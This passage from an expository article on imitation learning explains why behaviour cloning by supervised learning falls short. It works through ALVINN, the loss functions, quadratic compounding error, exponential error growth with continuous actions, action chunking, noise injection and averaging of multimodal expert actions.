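# The Limits of Supervised Imitation Learning: Random Experts, Regression and the Turn to Inverse Reinforcement Learning

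## Imitation learning as supervised learning

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Its simplest form is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train a network to label photographs. Each training example pairs what the expert saw at one moment with what the expert did, and the controller is a function fitted to predict the action from what the expert saw. This approach suits tasks that are easier to perform than to describe. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

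Steering a vehicle from camera images is the classic case. The first well-known system to do it with a learned network was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to drive a modified Chevy van. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the earliest version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than a person's driving, pairing each scene with the curvature that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on a human driver instead, but he recognised that a network trained only on accurate driving would get no examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

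By 1990, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image, with the driver's current steering direction as the target. The 30-by-32-pixel image fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The lack of recovery examples was now a practical problem, since a competent driver produces no pictures of the road from a van that has drifted a metre towards the ditch.

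Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as it would look from a van up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees (*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, 1990). The driver's steering direction would be wrong for a displaced van, so a simple steering model calculated the direction that would cancel the displacement and bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards. The 15 images then replaced 15 older ones in a store of 200, which kept the network from losing what it had learned about curves during a long straight stretch. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, the network could follow the training road and stretches of road it had never seen. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes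 a variant with sideways shifts only, seven each way in steps of 0.25 metres.

The recovery labels in this scheme came from geometry and from a designer who knew what recovery on a road looks like, not from the driver. That works for lane keeping, but it is much less obvious how to do the same for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup. Even on roads, this approach has limits. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related modern method used at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, which re-renders recorded video from shifted positions using estimated depth. The re-rendered images contain visual flaws that grow with the shift, and the policy learned to infer the right correction from those flaws instead of from the road.

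### The terms

A **state** is everything about the vehicle and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including position, speed, the shape of the road and other traffic. An **observation** is the part of the state that the learner receives, which for ALVINN was 960 pixel values. Introductory texts often merge the two. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the learner's input as the full state for simplicity, but warns that missing information may hurt performance. The distinction matters here because some of an expert's apparent randomness comes from the learner's lack of information. An **action** is what the controller does at one step, either a choice from a list (left, right, straight on) or a continuous quantity such as a steering angle.

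A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy maps each observation $o$ to a single action, $a = \pi(o)$. A stochastic policy maps it to a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid o)$, and samples an action from that distribution. The **expert**, which need not be human, supplies the behaviour to copy. For example, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) lists motion planners and scripted controllers alongside people who operate a robot remotely. A **demonstration** is one recorded run of the task, a sequence of observations and expert actions $(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$.

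The **task length** $T$ is the number of decisions in a run, and it gets large quickly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trains a network to set the throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second in the CARLA driving simulator, so one minute of driving has $T = 1{,}200$.

A **cost** $c(s,a)$ is a number that says how bad it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, for instance 1 whenever the vehicle is off the road and 0 otherwise. A **reward** is the same idea with the sign reversed. The total expected cost of a policy over a run is

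$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the subscript means that the policy's own actions produce the states. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the worst possible total is $T$. The learner in imitation learning never sees these numbers. They exist for the analyst, who wants to know how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert $\pi^*$, that is, the size of $J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)$. Santana describes cloning as resting on the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, drop that assumption, and they can afford to, since the shortfall compares the learner with the expert and not with perfection. A faithful copy of a mediocre driver counts as a success.

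### The objective and its three losses

Behaviour cloning is imitation by supervised learning on recorded expert observations and actions, with no further contact with the expert or the environment. Collect all the recorded pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, $N$ of them, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, such as every setting of the weights in a given network. Behaviour cloning picks

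$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi, o_i, a_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the policy's output for $o_i$ matches the expert's action $a_i$. The average runs over observations that the *expert's* behaviour produced, whereas in $J(\hat\pi)$ the learned policy produces its own. Kieto's network came within about 0.013 of the expert's steering on held-out frames, on a scale from −1 to 1, and Kieto rightly declines to treat this as evidence that it could drive.

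Most of the theory and practice uses one of three losses. These lead to quite different policies when, for example, the expert responds to the same observation by steering left (−0.5) 60% of the time and right (+0.5) the other 40%.

The **0-1 loss** applies to discrete actions and deterministic policies. It is 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 if they agree:

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} = \mathbb{1}[\pi(o) \neq a].$$

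The 0-1 loss penalises every mistake equally, however close the chosen action is to the expert's. Its average over the expert's states is the per-step error $\varepsilon$, the fraction of decisions on which the learner disagrees with the expert. In the example, the best policy always turns left and is still wrong 40% of the time. Theorists like this loss because it is easy to interpret, but practitioners rarely minimise it directly because it is flat almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow.

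**Squared error** applies to continuous actions:

$$\ell_{\text{sq}} = \lVert \pi(o) - a \rVert^2.$$

A regression policy is a deterministic policy trained to predict a continuous action, usually by minimizing squared error. This loss depends on how close the prediction is to the expert's action, and the policy minimizes it by predicting the expert's mean action. In the example, the mean is −0.1, which is almost straight ahead, a direction the expert never takes. Kieto uses squared error for steering and the Huber loss for throttle and brake. The Huber loss matches squared error (up to a factor of one half) for small errors and grows only linearly for large ones.

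**Log loss** applies to policies that output probabilities:

$$\ell_{\log} = -\log \pi(a \mid o).$$

Log loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's action, and infinite when it gives that action zero probability. In the example, the policy that minimises it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Log loss therefore pushes the learner towards the expert's whole distribution, not one summary of it. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) likewise equates minimising the cloning objective with minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, between the human's policy and the robot's. Language models also train on log loss, with the next piece of text as the action, which is why Foster and colleagues include text generation among their experiments.

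Log loss helps only as far as the policy class allows. A common choice for continuous actions is a Gaussian, a single bell curve whose centre $\mu(o)$ the network predicts. If its width $\sigma$ stays constant, then

$$-\log \pi(a \mid o) = \frac{(a - \mu(o))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

and minimising it is the same as minimising squared error. The centre lands on −0.1 again. To do better the policy needs a shape that can put weight on left and right and little in between.

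### Why an expert's actions vary

A **stochastic expert** is one whose action the learner's observation does not settle. This covers several quite different situations.

- Motor noise: a driver holding a lane lets the wheel wobble by a degree or so around the intended angle.
- Several equally good options: a person picks up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, an example from Gao and colleagues.
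- Differences between demonstrators: one driver brakes early before a bend and another brakes late, and both are in the data.
- Information the learner cannot see: a driver turns right because of a destination that does not appear in the camera image.

These can look alike in the recordings, because the learner sees only a spread of actions for similar observations. Motor noise usually gives one cluster around a sensible value, so its average is harmless and probably smoother than the original. The others can give **multimodal** actions, which fall into several separated groups for a single observation, each group a valid way to act. An early example comes from ALVINN, the 1988 network that steered a van. At a fork in the road, it could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering command often oscillated between them.

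Hidden information, unlike the other problems, has its own remedy, which is to give the learner the missing input. Kieto's simulator shows how easily the problem arises. The expert is CARLA's autopilot, which picks its turn at a junction at random. The learner receives a path of points along the road ahead, but where the road branches, the path follows the first branch on the map, so it can differ from the turn the autopilot is about to make. Kieto balanced the recordings by giving each feasible turn a quota. This fixes the shortage of turns in the data but not the ambiguity, because the same approach to the junction still precedes a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another. The resulting policy nonetheless drove for hours without a collision in Kieto's own runs, with no other vehicles on the road.

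How much real data varies in this way is unclear. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a rough measure by grouping the expert's states into ten clusters and the actions into ten, then calculating how often states in one cluster share that cluster's most common kind of action. The share was 63% for a simulated robot arm picking up an object and 30% for a simulated hand rotating one. The measure surely overstates the variation, because even a perfectly consistent expert would act differently in different states within the same cluster. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found little multimodality for a given observation in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive.

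### Three separate weaknesses

Behaviour cloning can fail in three ways that are easy to run together.

In *compounding error*, each small copying error changes the states that follow, so the policy can drift into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and errors grow over a long task.

A regression policy that copies an expert with several distinct ways of acting predicts an average of them, which may not be a valid action.

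A learner can need many more demonstrations to match a stochastic expert than a deterministic one, even if its policies can represent the expert's randomness exactly.

Compounding error, averaging and the problem of a random expert can each occur without the others. Errors can compound even if a driver always does the same thing at the same spot, because the learner still has finite data and an imperfect fit. Averaging can cause failure in a single decision, as when a robot learns from grasps at a cup's handle and rim and closes its gripper between them. A random expert can cause error even at a single junction where the learner simply counts left and right turns. One demonstration reveals a deterministic expert's choice, but if the expert goes left 60% of the time, the learner's estimate is typically still off by about five percentage points after a hundred demonstrations. This error involves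 no compounding or averaging of actions, yet it changes the learner's expected cost if one road is better than the other.

A remedy for one of these problems need not fix the others. A generative policy, which samples continuous actions from a learned distribution, can keep grasps at the handle and the rim separate, but a generative driving policy can still drift off the road. Collecting more expert labels in the states where a policy drifts does not stop a regression policy from averaging two good grasps. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the added difficulty of learning from a random expert persists even for algorithms that can consult the expert throughout training. In their survey, Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish errors in fitting the recorded actions from the averaging of distinct strategies and from the shift in states that a policy itself causes.

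Two established methods go beyond behaviour cloning on a fixed set of recordings. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reaches, adds those labels to the data and retrains. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then finds a policy that does well under it. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning as the two main branches of the field.

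## How small copying errors grow over a long task

To isolate compounding error, suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner observes the full state. The expert then takes exactly one action in each state, so every disagreement between the two is the learner's mistake.

In supervised learning, a model with low error on held-out data will also have low error in use, as long as both kinds of data come from the same source. This condition holds for a photograph classifier, since labelling one picture wrongly has no effect on the next, but it fails for a steering policy, whose errors change the images it receives. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches is called **covariate shift**. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that it can make the performance gap between behaviour cloning and the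 expert grow with the square of the task length.

### The quadratic bound

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in a state that the expert's own behaviour produced. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the average over the task:

$$\varepsilon_t = \Pr_{s_t \sim \pi^*}\left[\hat\pi(s_t) \neq \pi^*(s_t)\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t .$$

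Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of $\varepsilon$. As before, each step costs between 0 and 1.

Now imagine the learner and the expert driving two copies of the same van, with the same starting point and the same chance events along the way. Until the learner's first mistake, the two vans are in the same state and pay the same cost. The first mistake therefore always happens in a state that the expert also reaches, which is where $\varepsilon_t$ applies. The probability that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most

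$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_t .$$

After the first mistake, the vans may be in different places, and the training error carries no information about what the learner does there. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 more than the expert at every remaining step. The extra cost at step $t$ is then at most the probability of a mistake by step $t$. Adding up the steps gives

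$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake can lower its performance. The performance gap between the learner and the expert can never exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

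The middle expression also shows when the bound is tight. If the error is the same at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. To reach the full amount, all the error has to fall on the first decision. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, quote an example from the earlier Ross and Bagnell paper in which the learner's cost is

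$$J(\hat\pi) = (1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

A learner that goes wrong at the start with probability $\varepsilon T$, and then has a cost of 1 at all $T$ steps, has an expected extra cost of $\varepsilon T^2$. This could happen at a fork where the wrong branch is a one-way road with no exit. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner takes the wrong branch 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes on the expert's route. Its average error per step on that route is only 0.001, but its expected extra cost is 10.

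So the bound cannot be improved without assuming more about the task, though most tasks may not come close to it. If a van drifts half a metre and then returns to its lane, the mistake does very little harm.

The quadratic growth also depends on penalties being added at every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on predicting the performance of robot policies without running them, reworks the proof for tasks that succeed or fail only at the end, such as grasping an object. A failed grasp adds a single penalty of 1, however early the mistake came. The extra penalty is then at most the probability of making any mistake during the run, which is at most $T\varepsilon$.

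### Kääriäinen's sequence

A case with more typical errors comes from Matti Kääriäinen, who in 2006 studied a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training, the program always receives the correct previous item as input. At test time, it receives its own previous prediction. Ross and colleagues quote the result. If the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in training, the expected number of mistakes in a test sequence of length $T$ can be

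$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

A simple process produces this formula. Suppose that each item is a 0 or a 1 and that the correct item depends on the one before it, so that starting from the wrong item normally leads to another wrong one. A slip puts the program on the wrong track, where it stays until a second slip happens to put it right. If $w_t$ is the probability of being wrong at step $t$, then

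$$w_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,w_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-w_{t-1}), \qquad w_0 = 0,$$

which has the solution $w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$. Adding up $w_1$ to $w_T$ gives Kääriäinen's expression.

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives $50 - 45.77 + 0.5$, or about 4.7 expected mistakes. If errors did not propagate, there would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. The program gets the hundredth item wrong about 9% of the time, even though it slips only once in a thousand steps. The table shows how this changes with sequence length, keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.001.

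| Task length $T$ | Mistakes without propagation, $T\varepsilon$ | Kääriäinen's formula | Upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the task from 10 items to 100 multiplies the mistakes by almost 90, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Growth then slows, because a program that is already wrong half the time can't get much worse.

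### When the extra factor of T disappears

The quadratic bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. In 2024, Foster and colleagues asked how much worse than the expert the learner performs after seeing $n$ demonstrations. They proved that the bound on this gap grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically when the learner trains with log loss, the policy shares parameters across steps, and the policy class contains the expert.

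The main idea is to compare whole trajectories, not single steps. It is easiest to see when the learner chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. For any policy in $\Pi$, let $p$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert *at least once* during an expert run. A policy with a large $p$ is unlikely to survive many demonstrations, since the chance that it matches all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Adding up this chance over all the policies in $\Pi$ shows that, with probability at least 99%, every policy that matches all the demonstrations has

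$$p \le \frac{\ln(100\,|\Pi|)}{n}.$$

Behaviour cloning picks one of these survivors. It then matches the expert through an entire run with probability $1-p$, and at worst pays $T$ in the remaining cases. Therefore

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T\,\frac{\ln(100\,|\Pi|)}{n}.$$

For example, suppose there are a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $T = 100$. The chance of any disagreement during a run is at most about 0.0018, so the extra cost is at most 0.18. A single-step analysis would apply the same 0.0018 to $\varepsilon$, the error at one step, and multiply it by $T^2$, giving an extra cost of up to 18.

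Both calculations are correct, but the second doesn't use all the information in the demonstrations. Each demonstration tests a policy at all $T$ steps, so a policy that passes can't have an error of 0.0018 at every step unless the errors fall in the same few runs. The inequality $J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T^2\varepsilon$ still holds, and the fork example still reaches the bound. In that example, a mistake with probability $p$ at the first step makes the average error $\varepsilon = p/T$, so $T^2\varepsilon = Tp$.

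Log loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so

$$-\log P_\pi(\text{run}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \text{terms that do not depend on } \pi .$$

Minimising log loss step by step also finds the policy that makes the recorded *runs* most likely. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the difference between the learner's distribution over runs and the expert's, measured by Hellinger distance. If the expert is deterministic, a small Hellinger distance means that the learner rarely departs from the expert anywhere in the run. A separate problem is that the same distance gives a weaker guarantee on the learner's performance when the expert is random.

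Sharing parameters across steps keeps $\ln|\Pi|$ from growing with the length of the task, because one network with one set of weights has the same number of possible settings whether the task lasts ten steps or a thousand. If the learner instead chose a separate policy from a set $\Pi_1$ for each step, there would be $|\Pi_1|^T$ combinations. The logarithm would then be $T\ln|\Pi_1|$, and the second factor of $T$ would return. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers a similarly unfavourable case, in which the learner knows nothing about the expert's actions in states it has not visited. In the worst case under this assumption, even a learner that can query the expert during training does no better than behaviour cloning.

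The assumption that the expert lies inside the policy class is probably the hardest to defend. It guarantees that some policy in $\Pi$ agrees with all the demonstrations, however many there are. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that this assumption often cannot hold in practice, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from the human driver it copies. If even the best policy in $\Pi$ errs at some rate $\varepsilon$, more demonstrations will not remove that error, and the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound applies again.

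The remaining factor of $T$ comes from the cost, since an early mistake can spoil every later step. For tasks that only succeed or fail at the end, that factor disappears too, and the bound no longer depends on the task's length.

### Why continuous actions are harder

So far, an action has counted as right only if it exactly matches the expert's. This makes sense for a chess move or the next word of a text, but much less for a steering angle, where 0.1001 instead of 0.1000 would count as a mistake.

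Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show how badly exact matching fails. Suppose the expert's action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1, and the learner sees $n$ noiseless examples. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right action, but in the worst case its expected 0-1 loss is still 1. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ in the quadratic bound and the probability $p$ in the trajectory argument are then both 1. Both bounds still hold, but they don't rule out failure at every step.

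Rounding the actions to a finite list does not solve the problem either, because it leaves a small error that can grow over the run. If a van returns to the centre of the lane on its own, the error fades. But if the policy's reactions make the error 5% larger at every step, an error of one centimetre grows to 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

The natural way to rule out such growth is to assume that the system is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions, the resulting states must satisfy

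$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert, \qquad C \ge 1,\; 0<\rho<1 .$$

The effect of any disturbance thus shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ per step, much as a marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl settles back. A system is stable in *open loop* if disturbances shrink this way when the actions are fixed in advance. It is stable in *closed loop* with the expert if they shrink this way when the expert reacts to each state.

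One might expect behaviour cloning to be safe if both conditions hold and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it is not. Let $e_n$ be the action error on the expert's own states, added up over the run, that a good learner can achieve from $n$ demonstrations. There are tasks satisfying all of these conditions on which any algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy can suffer an extra cost of at least

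$$c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{T} e_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $T$, $L$ limits the steepness of the policy and $M$ limits its curvature. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for $T = 100$ and about 17,000 for $T = 200$. The result also covers policies that add the same random noise in every state. The large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows, so a few freak runs do not explain them.

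The theorem applies to any learning algorithm whose only data come from the expert, including behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction with the environment, and even methods that know the cost function.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof relies on two systems that produce the same demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The construction has a free parameter, and one choice of it gives the following numbers. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the action adds $a_x$ to one and $a_y$ to the other:

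$$\text{System A:}\quad x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + 0.3y_t + a_x, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.3x_t + 0.6y_t + a_y$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x_{t+1} = -0.95x_t + 0.3y_t + a_x, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.6y_t + a_y$$

Both systems are stable when left alone. In system A, $x$ would grow by 20% a step on its own, but it pushes $y$ in the opposite direction, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

Each system has its own expert. Expert A sets $a_x = -1.2x - 0.3y$ and $a_y = 0.3x$, while expert B sets $a_x = 0.95x - 0.3y$ and $a_y = 0$. Each expert brings $x$ to zero in one step and shrinks $y$ by 40% per step.

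Half of the demonstrations start with $x = 0$. In these, $x$ stays at zero and both experts choose $a_x = -0.3y$ and $a_y = 0$. The two experts' recordings are identical, so no amount of such data shows which system the learner is in or how the expert would respond if $x$ were not zero.

The other half start in a distant region where the correct action is a complicated function of the state. If the action is exactly right, the next state is the origin. The learner estimates this function from finitely many examples, so it lands slightly to one side, with a small non-zero $x$. The demonstrations contain no corrections in that direction.

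Near the origin, a smooth deterministic policy is almost linear. If it copies what the experts do when $x = 0$, it has the form $a_x \approx kx - 0.3y$ for some number $k$. The term $-0.3y$ cancels the pull of $y$ on $x$, which was what kept system A stable. From then on, each step multiplies $x$ by

$$1.2 + k \;\text{ in system A}, \qquad -0.95 + k \;\text{ in system B}.$$

To stop $x$ from growing, $k$ must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B, so no single value works for both. The best compromise is $k = -0.125$, which makes $x$ grow by 7.5% a step in both systems, and an initial error of 0.001 then passes 1 within 96 steps. The full proof adds nonlinear terms and joins the two regions smoothly, but the growth comes from this conflict between the two ranges.

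The policy that always outputs zero would be safe in both systems, but it would copy the expert poorly because it would miss the visible response to $y$. The difficulty therefore comes from applying an imperfect copy of the expert's feedback to a system that would have settled down by itself. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this difficulty by considering only policies that keep the true system stable.

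### The simulation and the exceptions

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on this construction. The expert keeps $x$ at zero, so they measured the largest value of $x$ that each policy reached. A network trained with squared error drifted further and further from zero. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. Action chunking, in which the policy carries out four or eight actions before observing again, improved it further, and the error of the chunked policies did not grow exponentially.

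During a single training run with $T = 32$, the squared-error policy's loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have given a worse policy than choosing an earlier one. Purely random actions also ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but because they did not depend on the state, the system's own stability stopped those errors from building up.

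This simulation is good evidence that the mechanism in the proof affects ordinary training, but it doesn't show much about how often real robots have this problem, because the researchers designed the task to be as awkward as possible.

Several kinds of policy avoid the theorem's conclusion, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose that $x_{t+1} = \pm\rho x_t + a_t$, where $\rho > 1$ and the learner does not know the sign. Any fixed response $a = kx$ fails for one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between $-\rho x$ and $+\rho x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps whichever sign is correct. Tossing a coin at each step to choose between the two responses also works with high probability, because each toss has an even chance of bringing $x$ to zero, where it stays. A deterministic policy can do the same if it switches abruptly between the responses at different distances from zero,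 but such a policy is not smooth. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the effects of its earlier actions.

These examples suggest that a diffusion policy, usually justified by its ability to represent several ways of acting, may help even if the expert acts in only one. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary. They also proved a weaker negative result for a broad class of policies with richer randomness, in which large errors occur only in rare runs.

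Better data can also limit how much errors grow. If the expert's states at each step are spread out in every direction, the demonstrations show how the expert responds to a non-zero $x$, which distinguishes the two systems. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the extra cost of plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy is then at most the error on the expert's data times a factor proportional to $T$, plus a small term for states that the data barely covers. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert, as long as the expert stabilises it.

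Without such data, unstable systems are much worse. A broom balanced on a hand is an everyday example, since it falls unless someone keeps correcting it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some systems of this kind, the extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\{2^{T}e_n,\; 1\}.$$

An error of one millionth can therefore reach full size in about 20 steps. This bound also holds for abrupt or random policies, policies with memory, and every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. The proof requires the state to have at least about $8\ln(2T)$ dimensions, which is 43 for $T = 100$. In one dimension, the methods described above still work.

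### Acting in chunks

Later in 2025, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues analysed two remedies that robotics researchers already used. They proved that action chunking can keep errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable in open loop, and that collecting more varied demonstrations can do the same in systems that are not. Neither remedy requires further contact with the expert after training begins.

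In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts the next $\ell$ actions and carries them all out before observing again. While a chunk is running, the policy can't make the harmful corrections that led to the lower bound, and a stable system shrinks the policy's errors. If the chunk is long enough, the error shrinks by more than the policy's next reaction can amplify it. Control engineers tend to distrust this approach because the policy also can't make useful corrections during a chunk.

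Suppose, for illustration, that the system shrinks a deviation by 20% a step and that the policy's reaction can multiply it by up to 5. A chunk of 8 steps is enough, since $0.8^8 \times 5 \approx 0.84$. If the reaction could multiply it by 50, the chunk would need 18 steps. The required length thus grows only with the logarithm of the amplification. Zhang and colleagues proved that beyond this length,

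$$\text{trajectory error} \le \text{constant} \times \text{error on the expert's data},$$

where the constant does not depend on $T$. The trajectory error adds up the squared distance between the learner's states and actions and the expert's, counting at most 1 per step.

Besides open-loop stability, the theorem requires that the policy's response to the state not be too steep, and that each predicted chunk match what some stable combination of policy and simulated system would produce. The simulated system need not be accurate, but ordinary training does not enforce this match, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

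An experiment tested the theory on a difficult simulated task from the robomimic benchmark, in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Learners were trained on 100 runs of a deterministic expert. Because the expert was deterministic and the learners observed the full state, neither variety in the expert's behaviour nor hidden information could explain a benefit from chunking. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the network had learned to predict mattered much less. This agrees with the theory, in which a policy that predicts many actions but carries out only the first gains no protection against growing errors.

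Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and holds it steady. The policy therefore acts on a stable system made up of the arm and its controller. The same researchers found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the MuJoCo physics simulator, which has no such controller beneath the policy.

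### Adding noise while the expert acts

For systems like HalfCheetah, no change to the policy is enough in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues studied a simple way to do this. In some runs, the expert chooses an action $\pi^*(s)$ and the machine carries it out with an added random disturbance of size up to $\sigma$. The recording keeps the expert's intended action, without the disturbance. The disturbances push the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections.

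The noise serves the same purpose as ALVINN's shifted camera images, but here the expert supplies the corrections. Like a learner's mistakes, the noise affects the system through actions, so it disturbs the system most in the directions where errors would grow quickly. The learner therefore gets the most examples of recovery in those directions, and it does not need examples in every direction.

If half of the runs are clean and half are noisy, and the expert, the system and the learned policy are all smooth, then

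$$\text{trajectory error} \lesssim \frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the mixed data}.$$

A factor of $T$ replaces the exponential factor, and under further conditions on the learner's errors, even the factor of $T$ fades with enough data. The noise can be fairly large, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

The demonstrations include clean runs because noise changes the average path of a nonlinear system. A learner trained only on noisy runs would have no examples on the expert's usual path. In some cases, its error would remain at least proportional to $\sigma^4$ however many demonstrations it had.

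On HalfCheetah, noise with $\sigma = 1$ changed each of the six action values by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Learners trained on recordings of these disturbed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the exact share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

Noise injection also performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and as DART, a method that adjusts the noise to resemble the learned policy's mistakes. On a simulated humanoid, both methods could do worse than simple noise. DAgger, for instance, collected some of its data from early policies that performed poorly. These experiments used trained networks as experts, which can respond to any disturbance instantly and without risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and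 did not determine how much repeatedly consulting the expert would add.

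## What regression learns from an expert who acts in several ways

A regression policy can fail if the expert acts in several ways, because squared error is lowest at the average of the expert's actions. This can happen even if the demonstrations are unlimited and the policy never drifts into unfamiliar states, so that errors cannot compound.

### Why squared error leads to the average

Take one observation $o$ and let $m(o) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o]$ be the mean of the expert's actions there. For any policy $\pi$,

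$$\pi(o) - a = \big(\pi(o) - m(o)\big) + \big(m(o) - a\big).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the expert's actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(o) - a\rVert^2 \mid o\big] = \lVert \pi(o) - m(o)\rVert^2 + 2\big(\pi(o)-m(o)\big)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[m(o) - a \mid o\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - m(o)\rVert^2 \mid o\big].$$

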